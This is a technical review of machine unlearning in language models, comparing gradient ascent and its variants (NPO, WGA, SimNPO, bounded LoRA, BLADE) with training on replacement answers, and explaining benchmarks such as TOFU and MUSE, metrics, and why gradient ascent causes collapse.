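# Removing knowledge from language models: training on replacement answers versus gradient ascent

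## What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. For a language model, that data might be somebody's home address, a series of novels or instructions for culturing a virus. Methods that target the model's answers mainly either lower the probability of the unwanted answer or train the model to give a different answer to the same question. Lowering the probability often makes the model produce repetitive nonsense, and researchers disagree about why this happens and whether training on a different answer is any safer.

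### How a model stores an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. The model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, turn the text so far into one raw score per token, its logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

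$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because the probabilities add up to one, training that lowers one token's probability must raise the total probability of the other tokens.

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Carlos Rivera's mailing address is", about an invented man. Before any unlearning, the model continued with "5000 Sierra Rd Bogota". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only three tokens could follow the prompt: "5000" with a logit of 4, "located" with 2 and "at" with 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

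Training rests on a measure of how badly the model predicted the token that really came next. This measure, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the training text reads "5000", the loss is $-\ln 0.84$, or about 0.17. If it reads "at", the loss is about 3.17. For a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$, the usual loss is the average over the answer's tokens:

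$$\ell = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \ln p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Gradient descent lowers this loss by calculating, for each weight, which direction of change would raise the loss, then moving the weight slightly the other way. After enough steps over enough text, the model assigns "5000" a high probability after Rivera's name. A large set of weights together makes this continuation likely, and the same weights also help produce many others, so the model has no separate record of the address that an engineer could look up and erase.

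### The standard for forgetting

The examples whose content should go form the forget set, and the examples whose content should stay form the retain set. The usual standard for judging an unlearned model is the retrained model, meaning one that somebody has trained from scratch without the forget set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the task as a minimisation. If $p^*$ stands for the output distribution of the retrained model and $D$ for some distance between distributions, unlearning looks for

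$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ contains the distributions that a given method can reach.

Retraining would meet this standard exactly, but for a large model it costs far too much to repeat at every request. Saving up requests for a single retraining run does not help much either. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The company has 30 days to handle each request, so it must finish removing the first person's data before the second request arrives. Retraining also requires knowing which documents to leave out, and a fact about a well-known person may come from many of them. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares finding them all to looking for a needle in a haystack.

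For these reasons, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models. Their goal is instead that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. This is looser than matching a retrained model, and I think it loses something.

A retrained model asked for Rivera's address would still reply in fluent sentences. It would decline to answer or, more probably, make up a plausible street. A model that replies with a string of punctuation marks has lost the address but still does not meet the original standard.

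People want unlearning for privacy, copyright and safety reasons. Article 17 of the GDPR gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) make the safety case in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Developers mostly rely on training models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts called jailbreaks. If the model lacks the hazardous knowledge, a successful jailbreak won't give them anything useful.

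Researchers disagree about how thorough the forgetting has to be in each case. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require real removal, while harmful knowledge may only need to be kept out of the model's outputs. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) accept suppression for copyrighted text, but for hazardous knowledge they count only true forgetting as a meaningful defence, because a determined attacker may have access to the weights.

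### Pushing an answer down, or teaching another

A model may have stored an address on Sierra Road as the answer to "What is Carlos Rivera's mailing address?" Reverse optimisation, a term from Xu and colleagues, changes the weights to raise the loss on this answer. Its simplest form is gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign flipped. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a milder variant whose updates shrink as the address becomes less likely. In both methods, the forgetting objective lowers the probability of the old address without specifying which answer should become more likely. "Reverse" refers only to the sign of the update. As Shankar and colleagues point out, gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path rather than retracing the original training.

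Forward learning, which Xu and colleagues call positive optimisation, keeps the question, swaps in a new answer and runs ordinary gradient descent on the pair. The replacement may be a refusal ("I do not know the answer"), a vague but relevant reply (Mr Rivera receives post through the usual channels) or a counterfactual (a specific false address in another city). Making the new answer more probable makes the old one less probable. However, somebody has to write the replacements, and the model learns whatever else is in them, including their tone and falsehoods. Qiu and colleagues describe the same idea as training on "substitute responses", and Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) call it relabelling in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*.

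In practice, researchers usually combine either direction with some training on the retain set, to hold the rest of the model in place.

### The test sets

Researchers can get around the lack of a retrained model by adding the knowledge themselves. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. They chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations beforehand, because in an early draft GPT-4 had put most of the births between 1970 and 1980 and often used "echoes" and "whispers" in book titles. They then fine-tuned existing models (trained them a little further) on the pairs. To get a retrained model, they needed only another short fine-tuning run without the forget set.

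TOFU's forget set covers 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the invented authors, which *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) counts as 40, 200 or 400 questions. The benchmark measures damage to other knowledge with questions increasingly distant from the forget set: some about the other invented authors, 100 about real authors and 117 about world facts. The model learns the invented facts in a few passes of fine-tuning, which may not store them in the weights as years of web text would, so success on TOFU is weak evidence about removing knowledge from the original training.

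Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, objected that earlier tests treated everything about a person as fit for deletion. They argue that where J.K. Rowling lives is private, but that a model should still be able to name her best-known work. Their benchmark, KnowUnDo, separates what a model should forget about each author or book from what it should retain. Its privacy part covers 60 invented authors, with 510 questions to forget (on address, email and parents) and 549 to retain (on matters such as genre and awards). Its copyright part covers 30 books, with requests to rewrite or extend a book in the forget set and requests for a review or a recommendation in the retain set.

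RWKU, the benchmark of Jin and colleagues, tests the removal of knowledge about 200 real and very famous people, which models acquired in their original training. A method receives only the person's name and the model, without a forget set or a retain set, so Jin and colleagues use the model to generate texts about the person and then apply unlearning to those. Of the 13,131 items that test whether the knowledge is gone, 6,984 are adversarial, such as role-play prompts designed to elicit the fact. Another 11,379 items test neighbouring knowledge. Nobody can supply a retrained model for comparison, so the scores measure only how much knowledge about the person can still be elicited and how much else the model has lost.

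MUSE uses longer texts, namely BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels, with a fan encyclopaedia as the retain set for the novels. It tests six properties. The model should not reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about its content, or let an outsider detect that the text was in the training data. It should also stay useful, cope with large forget sets and withstand repeated removal requests. The detection test matters for gradient ascent because that method raises the model's loss on the text. An outsider can often tell that a text was in the training data because the loss on it is unusually low, but an abnormally high loss also reveals this, since a model that had never been trained on the text would not assign it such a low probability.

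Li, Pan and colleagues built WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing instructions for causing harm, they chose questions on material that is close to dangerous knowledge or a component of it. Each question has four options, so a model that has forgotten the material should score about 25 per cent by guessing, while its scores on general tests should not change.

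### The measures

ROUGE-L compares a model's answer with a reference answer by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The recall version divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. One TOFU reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". If a model gives the same sentence but replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance", it scores 0.8 even though the answer is wrong. The correct paraphrase "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" scores about 0.5.

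Low scores can also mislead. Maini and colleagues report that Meta's Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU questions before it had seen any of the authors they cover, and 0.98 after fine-tuning. A model that doesn't know the answers therefore scores roughly a third, presumably because its fluent guesses share words with the right answers. A score near zero on the forget set suggests something other than ignorance.

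Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, $e^{\ell}$, and measures how poorly the model predicts a text. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.11. Researchers read low values as a sign of fluency, but repetitive text also scores low, because after ten copies of a word an eleventh is easy to predict. In one case from Xu and colleagues, a damaged model's output, which repeated "at" over and over, had a perplexity of 1.22, compared with 7.43 for the original model's well-formed sentence.

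TOFU's own pair of measures tries to do better. Forget quality starts from the truth ratio, which for each question compares the probability of five false answers $\hat a$ with that of a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the true one, after correcting for length:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

A value well below 1 means that the model still favours the true answer. Maini and colleagues compute this ratio on every forget-set question for the unlearned model and the retrained model, then compare the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the p-value of that test. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the models, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as evidence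 of meaningful forgetting. Comparing a model trained on all the authors with one never trained on the forgotten tenth gave a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. The same difference between two models gives a much smaller p-value with 400 questions than with 40, so scores from forget sets of different sizes are not comparable.

Model utility measures how well the model keeps the knowledge it should retain. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, which come from three scores (the probability of the right answer, ROUGE-L and a rescaled truth ratio) on each of three question sets (retained authors, real authors and world facts). A single very low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have a harmonic mean of 0.08 and an ordinary average of 0.80. Both measures are still in use, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning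 via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) selects its models by the harmonic mean of the two.

Forget quality uses only the probabilities a model assigns to sentences that GPT-4 wrote in advance, and model utility leaves out the forget set. Neither metric measures the text that a model writes in reply to a forget-set question, so a model can score well on both and still answer every question about a forgotten author with meaningless text.

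## How gradient ascent and its milder variants work

Early work on unlearning in neural networks mostly made image classifiers forget a whole class, such as cats or ships. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) instead tried to remove particular sequences of tokens from language models. They applied gradient ascent to 200-token passages that GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights, had memorised from its training data.

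Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point, so Jang and colleagues added one. They measured how much of a passage the model could still reproduce word for word and how often its first choice of next token was correct. Training ended once both figures fell below the averages for text the model had never seen. In the largest model, the share of correct first choices started at 93 per cent and had to fall below 34 per cent.

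When the largest model forgot 32 passages at once, its average accuracy on nine general tests fell only from 52.3 to 51.9 per cent. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 43.4 to 39.9 per cent, and its score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6. Forgetting 128 passages at once did substantial damage at every model size, but forgetting the same passages in four successive batches of 32 did almost none. Gradient ascent therefore worked when the forget set was small, the model was large and training stopped in time. Most later variants try to build some of these limits into the training objective.

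### The push on each logit

Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid q)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the whole answer $a$. Gradient ascent minimises the average log-probability of the forget-set answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\in\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid q)\right], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}$$

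Here $\mathcal{D}_f$ is the forget set and $\eta$ is the step size. The logarithm of a probability decreases without bound as the probability approaches zero, so this objective has no minimum.

The effect on a single prediction follows from the softmax formula. If $y$ is the token to forget, its loss is

$$\ell = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Differentiating the sum with respect to the logit $z_v$ gives $e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is $p_v$. The first term adds $-1$ for the target token and nothing for any other. An ascent step applied directly to the logits therefore changes them by

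$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\, p_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

The target's logit falls in proportion to $1-p_y$, and every other logit rises in proportion to that token's own probability.

In the earlier example, "5000" had a probability of 0.84 after Carlos Rivera's name, "located" 0.11 and "at" 0.04. With a step size of 1, the first step lowers the logit of "5000" by 0.16 and raises the other two by 0.11 and 0.04. After eight steps, "5000" has a probability of about 0.006 and "located" has 0.97. By then each step lowers the logit of "5000" by 0.99, over six times as much as the first.

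Ordinary training, by contrast, raises the target's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$, so the push shrinks as the model learns the token. Gradient ascent pushes least while the model still knows the answer and hardest once the model has forgotten it. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with the whole vector of logit gradients. If all the probability ends up on one other token, that vector has length $\sqrt{2}$ instead of shrinking to zero.

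A real update changes the logits only by changing the weights. Garg and colleagues prove that if the loss rises without limit, the logits must too. Then either the last layer's weights grow indefinitely, or their gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps. The proof concerns a plain feedforward network under pure ascent, and real unlearning runs often last only a few dozen steps, so the result describes a tendency and does not predict when a given model will fail.

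Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, explain the excess differently. The gradient of $\ln p$ equals $\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$, and they blame the factor $1/p$ for giving increasing weight to tokens that the model has already forgotten. But $\nabla p$ also shrinks. With respect to the target's logit, it equals $p(1-p)$, so the factors of $p$ cancel and leave $1-p$. The push on the logits therefore levels off. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, write that gradient ascent produces arbitrarily large gradients. This can be true only of the gradients with respect to the weights, through the kind of growth that Garg and colleagues describe.

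### Adding a retain term

The retain-set training that usually accompanies gradient ascent takes two common forms. Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on that set, so each update goes down one slope and up the other:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha_r \nabla_\theta \ell_r + \alpha_f \nabla_\theta \ell_f$$

Here $\ell_r$ and $\ell_f$ are the losses on the retain and forget sets, and the two $\alpha$ values set their relative strength. The other common choice is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, on retain-set text:

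$$\mathcal{K}_{r}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_r}\left[\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x)}\right]$$

The ordinary loss raises the probability of only the token that appears in the retain text. The KL penalty keeps the whole distribution close to the original model's, including the second and third most likely words, so it also preserves the original model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues added each to NPO and found that the KL penalty preserved retained knowledge better.

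The KL penalty and the ordinary retain loss do little until the model has already been damaged. At the first step, the current model and the original are identical, so the KL penalty has a gradient of zero and the update is pure gradient ascent. The retain loss starts out almost as weak. If the model gives a retained token a probability of 0.98, the gradient on that token's logit has a magnitude of 0.02, compared with nearly 1 for a token the model has already forgotten. This imbalance fits earlier work, cited in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates in gradient difference.

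A larger weight on the retain term shifts the balance, but the combined objective still has no minimum, because the total keeps falling as long as training can make Rivera's address less likely while the retain loss stays finite. Neither term protects text that differs greatly from the retain set or specifies what the model should reply when somebody asks for the address.

Wang and colleagues ran gradient ascent with the KL penalty on TOFU. Llama-2-7B's model utility fell from 0.63 to 0.54 when it had to forget 1 per cent of the invented authors, and to zero at 5 and 10 per cent. Garg and colleagues found that the weights still grew excessively under gradient difference.

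Even a stable run would not reach the retrained model. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, write gradient difference as minimising $\mathcal{R} - \rho\mathcal{F}$, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the retain loss with a small penalty on large weights, $\mathcal{F}$ is the forget loss and $\rho$ is the strength of the ascent. Retraining minimises $\mathcal{R}$ alone, so the two objectives are the same only when there is no ascent ($\rho = 0$).

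For linear regression they calculate the gap exactly. With a single forget example it reduces to

$$\text{gap} = \frac{s}{1-s}\,e$$

where $e$ is the error that a retrained model would make on that example. The quantity $s$ grows with $\rho$ and with how distinctive the example is beside the retain data. At $s = 0.3$ the unlearned model's error exceeds the retrained model's by 43 per cent. At $s = 0.9$ the excess is nine times the retrained model's error, and at $s = 1$ the minimum disappears. In this setting, gradient difference makes the model worse on the forgotten example than a model that never saw it. The formula is only a local approximation for neural networks, but the mismatch between the objectives holds for any model.

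### Negative preference optimisation

*Negative Preference Optimization* derives NPO from a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by treating the forget-set answer as the rejected one and deleting the preferred one. Let $r = \pi_\theta(a \mid q)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid q)$ be the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. What remains of the preference loss is

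$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\ln \sigma(-\beta \ln r)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\ln\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic sigmoid, and $\beta$ is a positive constant chosen by the researcher. The second form follows because $\sigma(-\beta \ln r) = 1/(1+r^\beta)$. The loss approaches zero as $r$ approaches zero, so it is bounded below, unlike the gradient ascent objective.

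To find the gradient, differentiate $\ln(1+r^\beta)$ with respect to $\ln r$, which gives $\beta r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The $\beta$ cancels the one in front, and since the original model is fixed, $\nabla \ln r = \nabla \ln \pi_\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[W\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid q)\right], \qquad W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta} = \frac{2\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta}$$

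This is the gradient ascent update multiplied by $W$. The target's logit falls in proportion to $W(1-p_y)$, and the logit of each other token $v$ rises in proportion to $W p_v$. NPO therefore moves probability more slowly within a prediction, without changing which tokens receive it.

How soon the brake acts depends on $\beta$:

| Probability of the answer relative to the start | $W$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | $W$ at $\beta = 0.5$ | $W$ at $\beta = 1$ |
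|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times lower | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| $10^{10}$ times lower | 0.18 | 0.00002 | 0.0000000002 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become 100 times less likely is still pushed down about three-quarters as strongly as at the start. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

The brake takes effect sooner on long answers than the table suggests, because $r$ is the product of the changes in probability of all the answer's tokens. If each token of a 20-token answer falls to about a third of its original probability, the whole answer becomes about $10^{10}$ times less likely. A one-word answer has few tokens to multiply, so with the same $\beta$ the brake takes effect later.

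*Negative Preference Optimization* proves that, for logistic regression on forget examples that are nearly unrelated to one another, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point by a distance proportional to the number of steps. Under NPO, the distance grows with the logarithm of that number, which is far slower but still has no limit. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the paper's TOFU experiments use AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient and so can partly undo a uniform weakening of the gradient. When training also includes a retain term, that term makes up more of each update as $W$ falls, and AdamW's rescaling does not undo this effect.

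Wang and colleagues estimated how much harm a training step on each forget-set example would do by taking the dot product of the example's gradient with the gradient of the loss on retained data. NPO tended to give larger weights to examples that did little harm, although those examples also contributed less to forgetting. Some examples with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 did considerable harm. The weight depends only on how far an answer's probability has fallen, so any match between weight and harm is coincidental.

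Retain training can also improve the forgetting itself. On the TOFU task of forgetting 10 per cent of the authors, *Negative Preference Optimization* reports that forget quality rose as the weight on the retain loss increased from 0 to 2, then fell between 2 and 5. The paper suggests that retain examples preserve the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, which brings the output closer to the fluent wrong answers of a retrained model.

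### Changing the weight: WGA and SimNPO

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which Wang and colleagues introduced, applies the brake to each token separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\sum_i w_i \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})\right], \qquad w_i = \pi_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})^{\alpha}$$

If the optimiser treats $w_i$ as a constant within each step, the push on the target's logit becomes $p^\alpha(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ does. Wang and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$ for most of their TOFU runs, which gives a token with a probability of 0.5 a weight of only 0.03. They describe the mechanism as a form of early stopping.

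With the KL penalty added, WGA kept Llama-2-7B's utility at 0.64 when the model forgot 5 per cent of the authors, whereas gradient ascent had reduced it to zero. WGA's forget quality was about $10^{-16}$, compared with $10^{-10}$ for NPO, and both are far below the 0.05 that would suggest a match with the retrained model. Wang and colleagues aim to remove as much of the targeted knowledge as possible rather than to imitate a model that never had it.

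SimNPO keeps a weight for the whole answer but drops the comparison with the original model. In the formulation of Zhao and colleagues, NPO's weight is $\sigma(-\beta(\ell - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, which equals $W/2$, and SimNPO's is $\sigma(-\beta\tilde\ell)$, where $\tilde\ell$ is the current loss on the answer. An answer that was already unlikely before unlearning therefore gets a small weight from the start.

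Zhao and colleagues compared NPO and SimNPO by making a small network forget one digit from MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. SimNPO at $\beta = 2.5$ gave the ascent term weights of around 0.0001, which practically turned it off and produced the closest match to the retrained network. NPO at $\beta = 0.1$ had nearly uniform weights and behaved like gradient difference. Swapping the two $\beta$ values also swapped the behaviours, so much of the apparent difference between the methods came from $\beta$.

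The mechanism that slows gradient ascent can also act too soon, before the model has forgotten enough. Li and colleagues tested NPO and SimNPO on Llama 3.1 8B, trying to make it forget 10 per cent of the TOFU authors. On a score where higher values mean less memorised knowledge, the original model got 0.01 and the retrained model 0.57. NPO matched the retrained model at 0.57, while SimNPO reached only 0.18. Their utility scores were almost equal, at 0.70 for NPO and 0.72 for SimNPO.

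### Putting a limit on the loss or the weights

Researchers have also tried to make the push stop altogether. Some replace the cross-entropy on the forget set with another function, such as an inverted hinge loss. Garg and colleagues keep the cross-entropy and limit the weights. They freeze the original weights and train a small added matrix, the product $AB^{\top}$ of two narrow ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Before adding this matrix to the feedforward layers, they pass each of its entries through a bounded function $\phi$, such as a sine or the hyperbolic tangent:

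$$W' = W_0 + \phi(AB^{\top})$$

Each entry of $W_0$ can then move by at most a fixed amount, however long the ascent continues. The gradient at the logits is still $1-p$, but less of it reaches the trainable parameters as they grow, because the hyperbolic tangent flattens out for large inputs.

BLADE, the method of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, replaces the forget loss itself. They object that NPO's push weakens but never reaches zero. Their loss uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, which is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely:

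$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BLADE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; \tau \ln V - H(p_t)\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the forget text, $V$ is the vocabulary size and $\tau$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the entropy at a position reaches $\tau \ln V$, the gradient there is zero. Below that threshold, a descent step applied directly to the logits changes each of them in proportion to $-p_v(\ln p_v + H)$. The update no longer depends on which token is to be forgotten. It lowers the logits of the most likely tokens and raises those of the unlikely ones, so it also lowers the logit of a word such as "located" that gained probability when "5000" lost it.

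The threshold equals the entropy of a choice among $V^\tau$ equally likely tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and, for illustration, $\tau = 0.5$, that is about 179 tokens at each position. A model retrained without the data, if asked for Rivera's address, would be unsure of the street but nearly certain of most of the small words around it. The clamp stops the forgetting at a definite point, but the resulting model need not resemble a retrained one.

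Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combine this loss with LoRA and with several steps of retain training before each forgetting step. They also increase the weight on the retain loss quickly whenever that loss exceeds a set limit, and reduce it slowly afterwards. They tested BLADE on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using an average of utility and two measures of how little of the true answer remains. BLADE scored at least 0.80 at every forget-set size, while the retrained model scored 0.655 when the forget set was 1 per cent of the authors. Even a model never trained on the authors shares some wording with the true answers, so a method can raise this average by forgetting more than the retrained model does.

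## What gradient ascent does to a model's predictions

Limits on the loss or the weights guard against what *Negative Preference Optimization* calls catastrophic collapse. In one of its experiments, Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5 per cent of the TOFU authors in ten passes through the forget set. Under gradient ascent, model utility quickly fell to zero. Forget quality improved briefly and then fell too, since a retrained model doesn't write gibberish. When the forget set covered 1 per cent of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step. At 5 and 10 per cent, it never reached 0.05. Stopping at the peak would limit the damage, but the right moment varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

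Several explanations of collapse build on the fact that the gradient ascent loss still pushes a token down at nearly full strength after the model has forgotten it.

### Drift without a limit

*Negative Preference Optimization* attributes the damage to how fast the model moves away from its starting point, and shows the effect in a small linear classifier. Each class $l$ has a weight vector $\theta_l$, and its logit for an input $x$ is the dot product $\theta_l \cdot x$. Even after the classifier has forgotten example $x_i$ and gives the old label $l$ a probability near zero, every ascent step still subtracts about $\eta x_i$ from $\theta_l$. The steps don't shrink, so the logit falls linearly for as long as training continues.

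The same step also affects other inputs. For an input $x'$, the logit of class $l$ changes by

$$\Delta z_l(x') \approx -\eta\, x_i \cdot x'$$

If the two inputs have nothing in common, their dot product is zero and the logit for $x'$ does not change. If both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.5, the logit for $x'$ falls by 5 when the logit for $x_i$ falls by 10, even if $l$ is the right answer for $x'$. Drift therefore does damage only where inputs overlap. Overlap is hard to avoid in a language model, because the forget-set answers contain words such as "the" and "in", and gradient ascent lowers the logits for those words along with the logits for names and dates.

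The theorem on linear drift in logistic regression covers less than this. Besides nearly unrelated forget examples, it assumes that their lengths lie within fixed bounds and that their number, $n_f$, does not exceed the number of input dimensions. It measures the distance from the start after $t$ steps as

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n_f} \big(x_i \cdot (\theta_t - \theta_0)\big)^2}$$

which is the combined change in the logits of the forget examples themselves. It proves that forgetting goes on indefinitely, but not that anything happens to retained examples.

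A small experiment in the same paper fills part of this gap. It used 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples, each with 16 dimensions. In one version, the examples came from two clouds with different centres. The classifier passed them through 128 fixed random features, and the researchers trained only the layer on top. The model was small enough to retrain without the forget set, so they could measure the KL divergence between the retrained model's predictions and the unlearned model's. On the forget set, gradient ascent came within 0.005 of the retrained model in 1,200 steps. On the retain set, its divergence kept growing even with a retain term in the loss, while that of NPO with a retain term grew slowly and then levelled off. The researchers had picked learning rates that kept gradient ascent stable for 2,000 steps, so that choice did not favour NPO.

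Garg and colleagues extend the argument to networks with many layers. Their proof uses the margin $m$, the gap between the highest of the other logits and the logit of the token to forget. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the loss $\ell$ satisfies

$$m \;\le\; \ell \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1 + (V-1)\,e^{m}\right)$$

For a vocabulary of 32,000, a loss of 50 requires a margin between about 39.6 and 50. If the loss grows without limit, the margin does too, and at least one logit must become arbitrarily large or arbitrarily negative.

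In the last layer, either the weights $W$ or their gradients grow, depending on whether the incoming activations $a$ stay bounded. The logits are $z = W a$, so $W$ must grow if $a$ stays bounded. If $a$ grows without bound, the gradient for $W$ grows instead, because it is the product of $a$ and a logit gradient that never shrinks to zero.

Under stronger assumptions, a further theorem shows that the gradients also grow in earlier layers. The activations entering the last layer must stay bounded, a fixed share of the logit gradient must lie along the direction that the last layer stretches most, and the layers in between must let some of the signal through at every step. The last condition seems too weak for the conclusion, because the gradients in the earlier layers can stay small if the share that gets through is always positive but shrinks as fast as $W$ grows.

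The theorem's larger assumption is that the loss goes to infinity. Many language models rescale the activations just before the output layer, and LoRA training often leaves that layer frozen. If the rescaling is fixed too, the logits are bounded, and so is the loss. Growth can still be severe within those bounds, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

Garg and colleagues observed that gradients grew severely with LoRA. They used gradient difference to train Phi-1.5, a model with about 1.3 billion weights, to forget 10 per cent of the TOFU authors. Over 1,000 steps, the gradients in the feedforward layers reached around $10^5$. When they passed the added weights through a sine function, these gradients stayed between 10 and 100. Gradients in the attention layers grew much less in both cases.

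Bounding the weights also prevented most of the damage. Utility was 0.52 for the original model, 0.28 with ordinary LoRA, 0.49 with the hyperbolic tangent as the bound, and 0.52 with the sine. Forget quality was about $10^{-15}$ with ordinary LoRA, 0.34 with the hyperbolic tangent, and 0.94 with the sine.

This is better evidence than the theorem because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect changed with it. However, the sine version is confounded because applying a sine to every entry turns a low-rank matrix into a high-rank one, which gives the model more ways to fit both objectives. So I put more weight on the hyperbolic tangent version.

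The support is weaker on the news articles in MUSE, where the model kept less of the knowledge it was meant to retain with the bounded versions than with ordinary LoRA (42.1 and 31.4 against 50.9, from 55.2 before unlearning). However, ordinary LoRA had not stopped the model from reproducing the articles word for word. The paper's results also need some caution because its text gives forget quality for a 70-billion-weight Llama model as 0.85 to 0.92, while its table gives 0.42 to 0.48.

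### Measuring the harm to retained text

Large weights and gradients don't show how much other knowledge a model has lost. The dot products that Wang and colleagues used to examine NPO's weights come from a more general measure, which they call the gradient effect or G-effect. At a given training step, it multiplies the gradient of the unlearning objective $\mathcal{L}_u$ by the gradient of the ordinary loss $\ell_D$ on some set of text $D$:

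$$e_D = \nabla_\theta \ell_D \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u$$

A small update with step size $\eta$ changes the loss on $D$ by about $-\eta\, e_D$. A negative G-effect $e_D$ therefore means the update makes the model worse on $D$. A good unlearning step has a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more on the retain set. In principle, such a step exists unless the gradients on the two sets point in exactly the same direction.

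Wang and colleagues tracked the measure over about 60 steps of gradient ascent, used to make Llama-2-7B forget 5 per cent of the TOFU authors. On the forget set, it fell from about zero to $-3.5 \times 10^5$. On the retain set, it was also negative, with a similar size and course. Most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40. The values then returned towards zero, which means that later steps did less additional harm, not that the model recovered.

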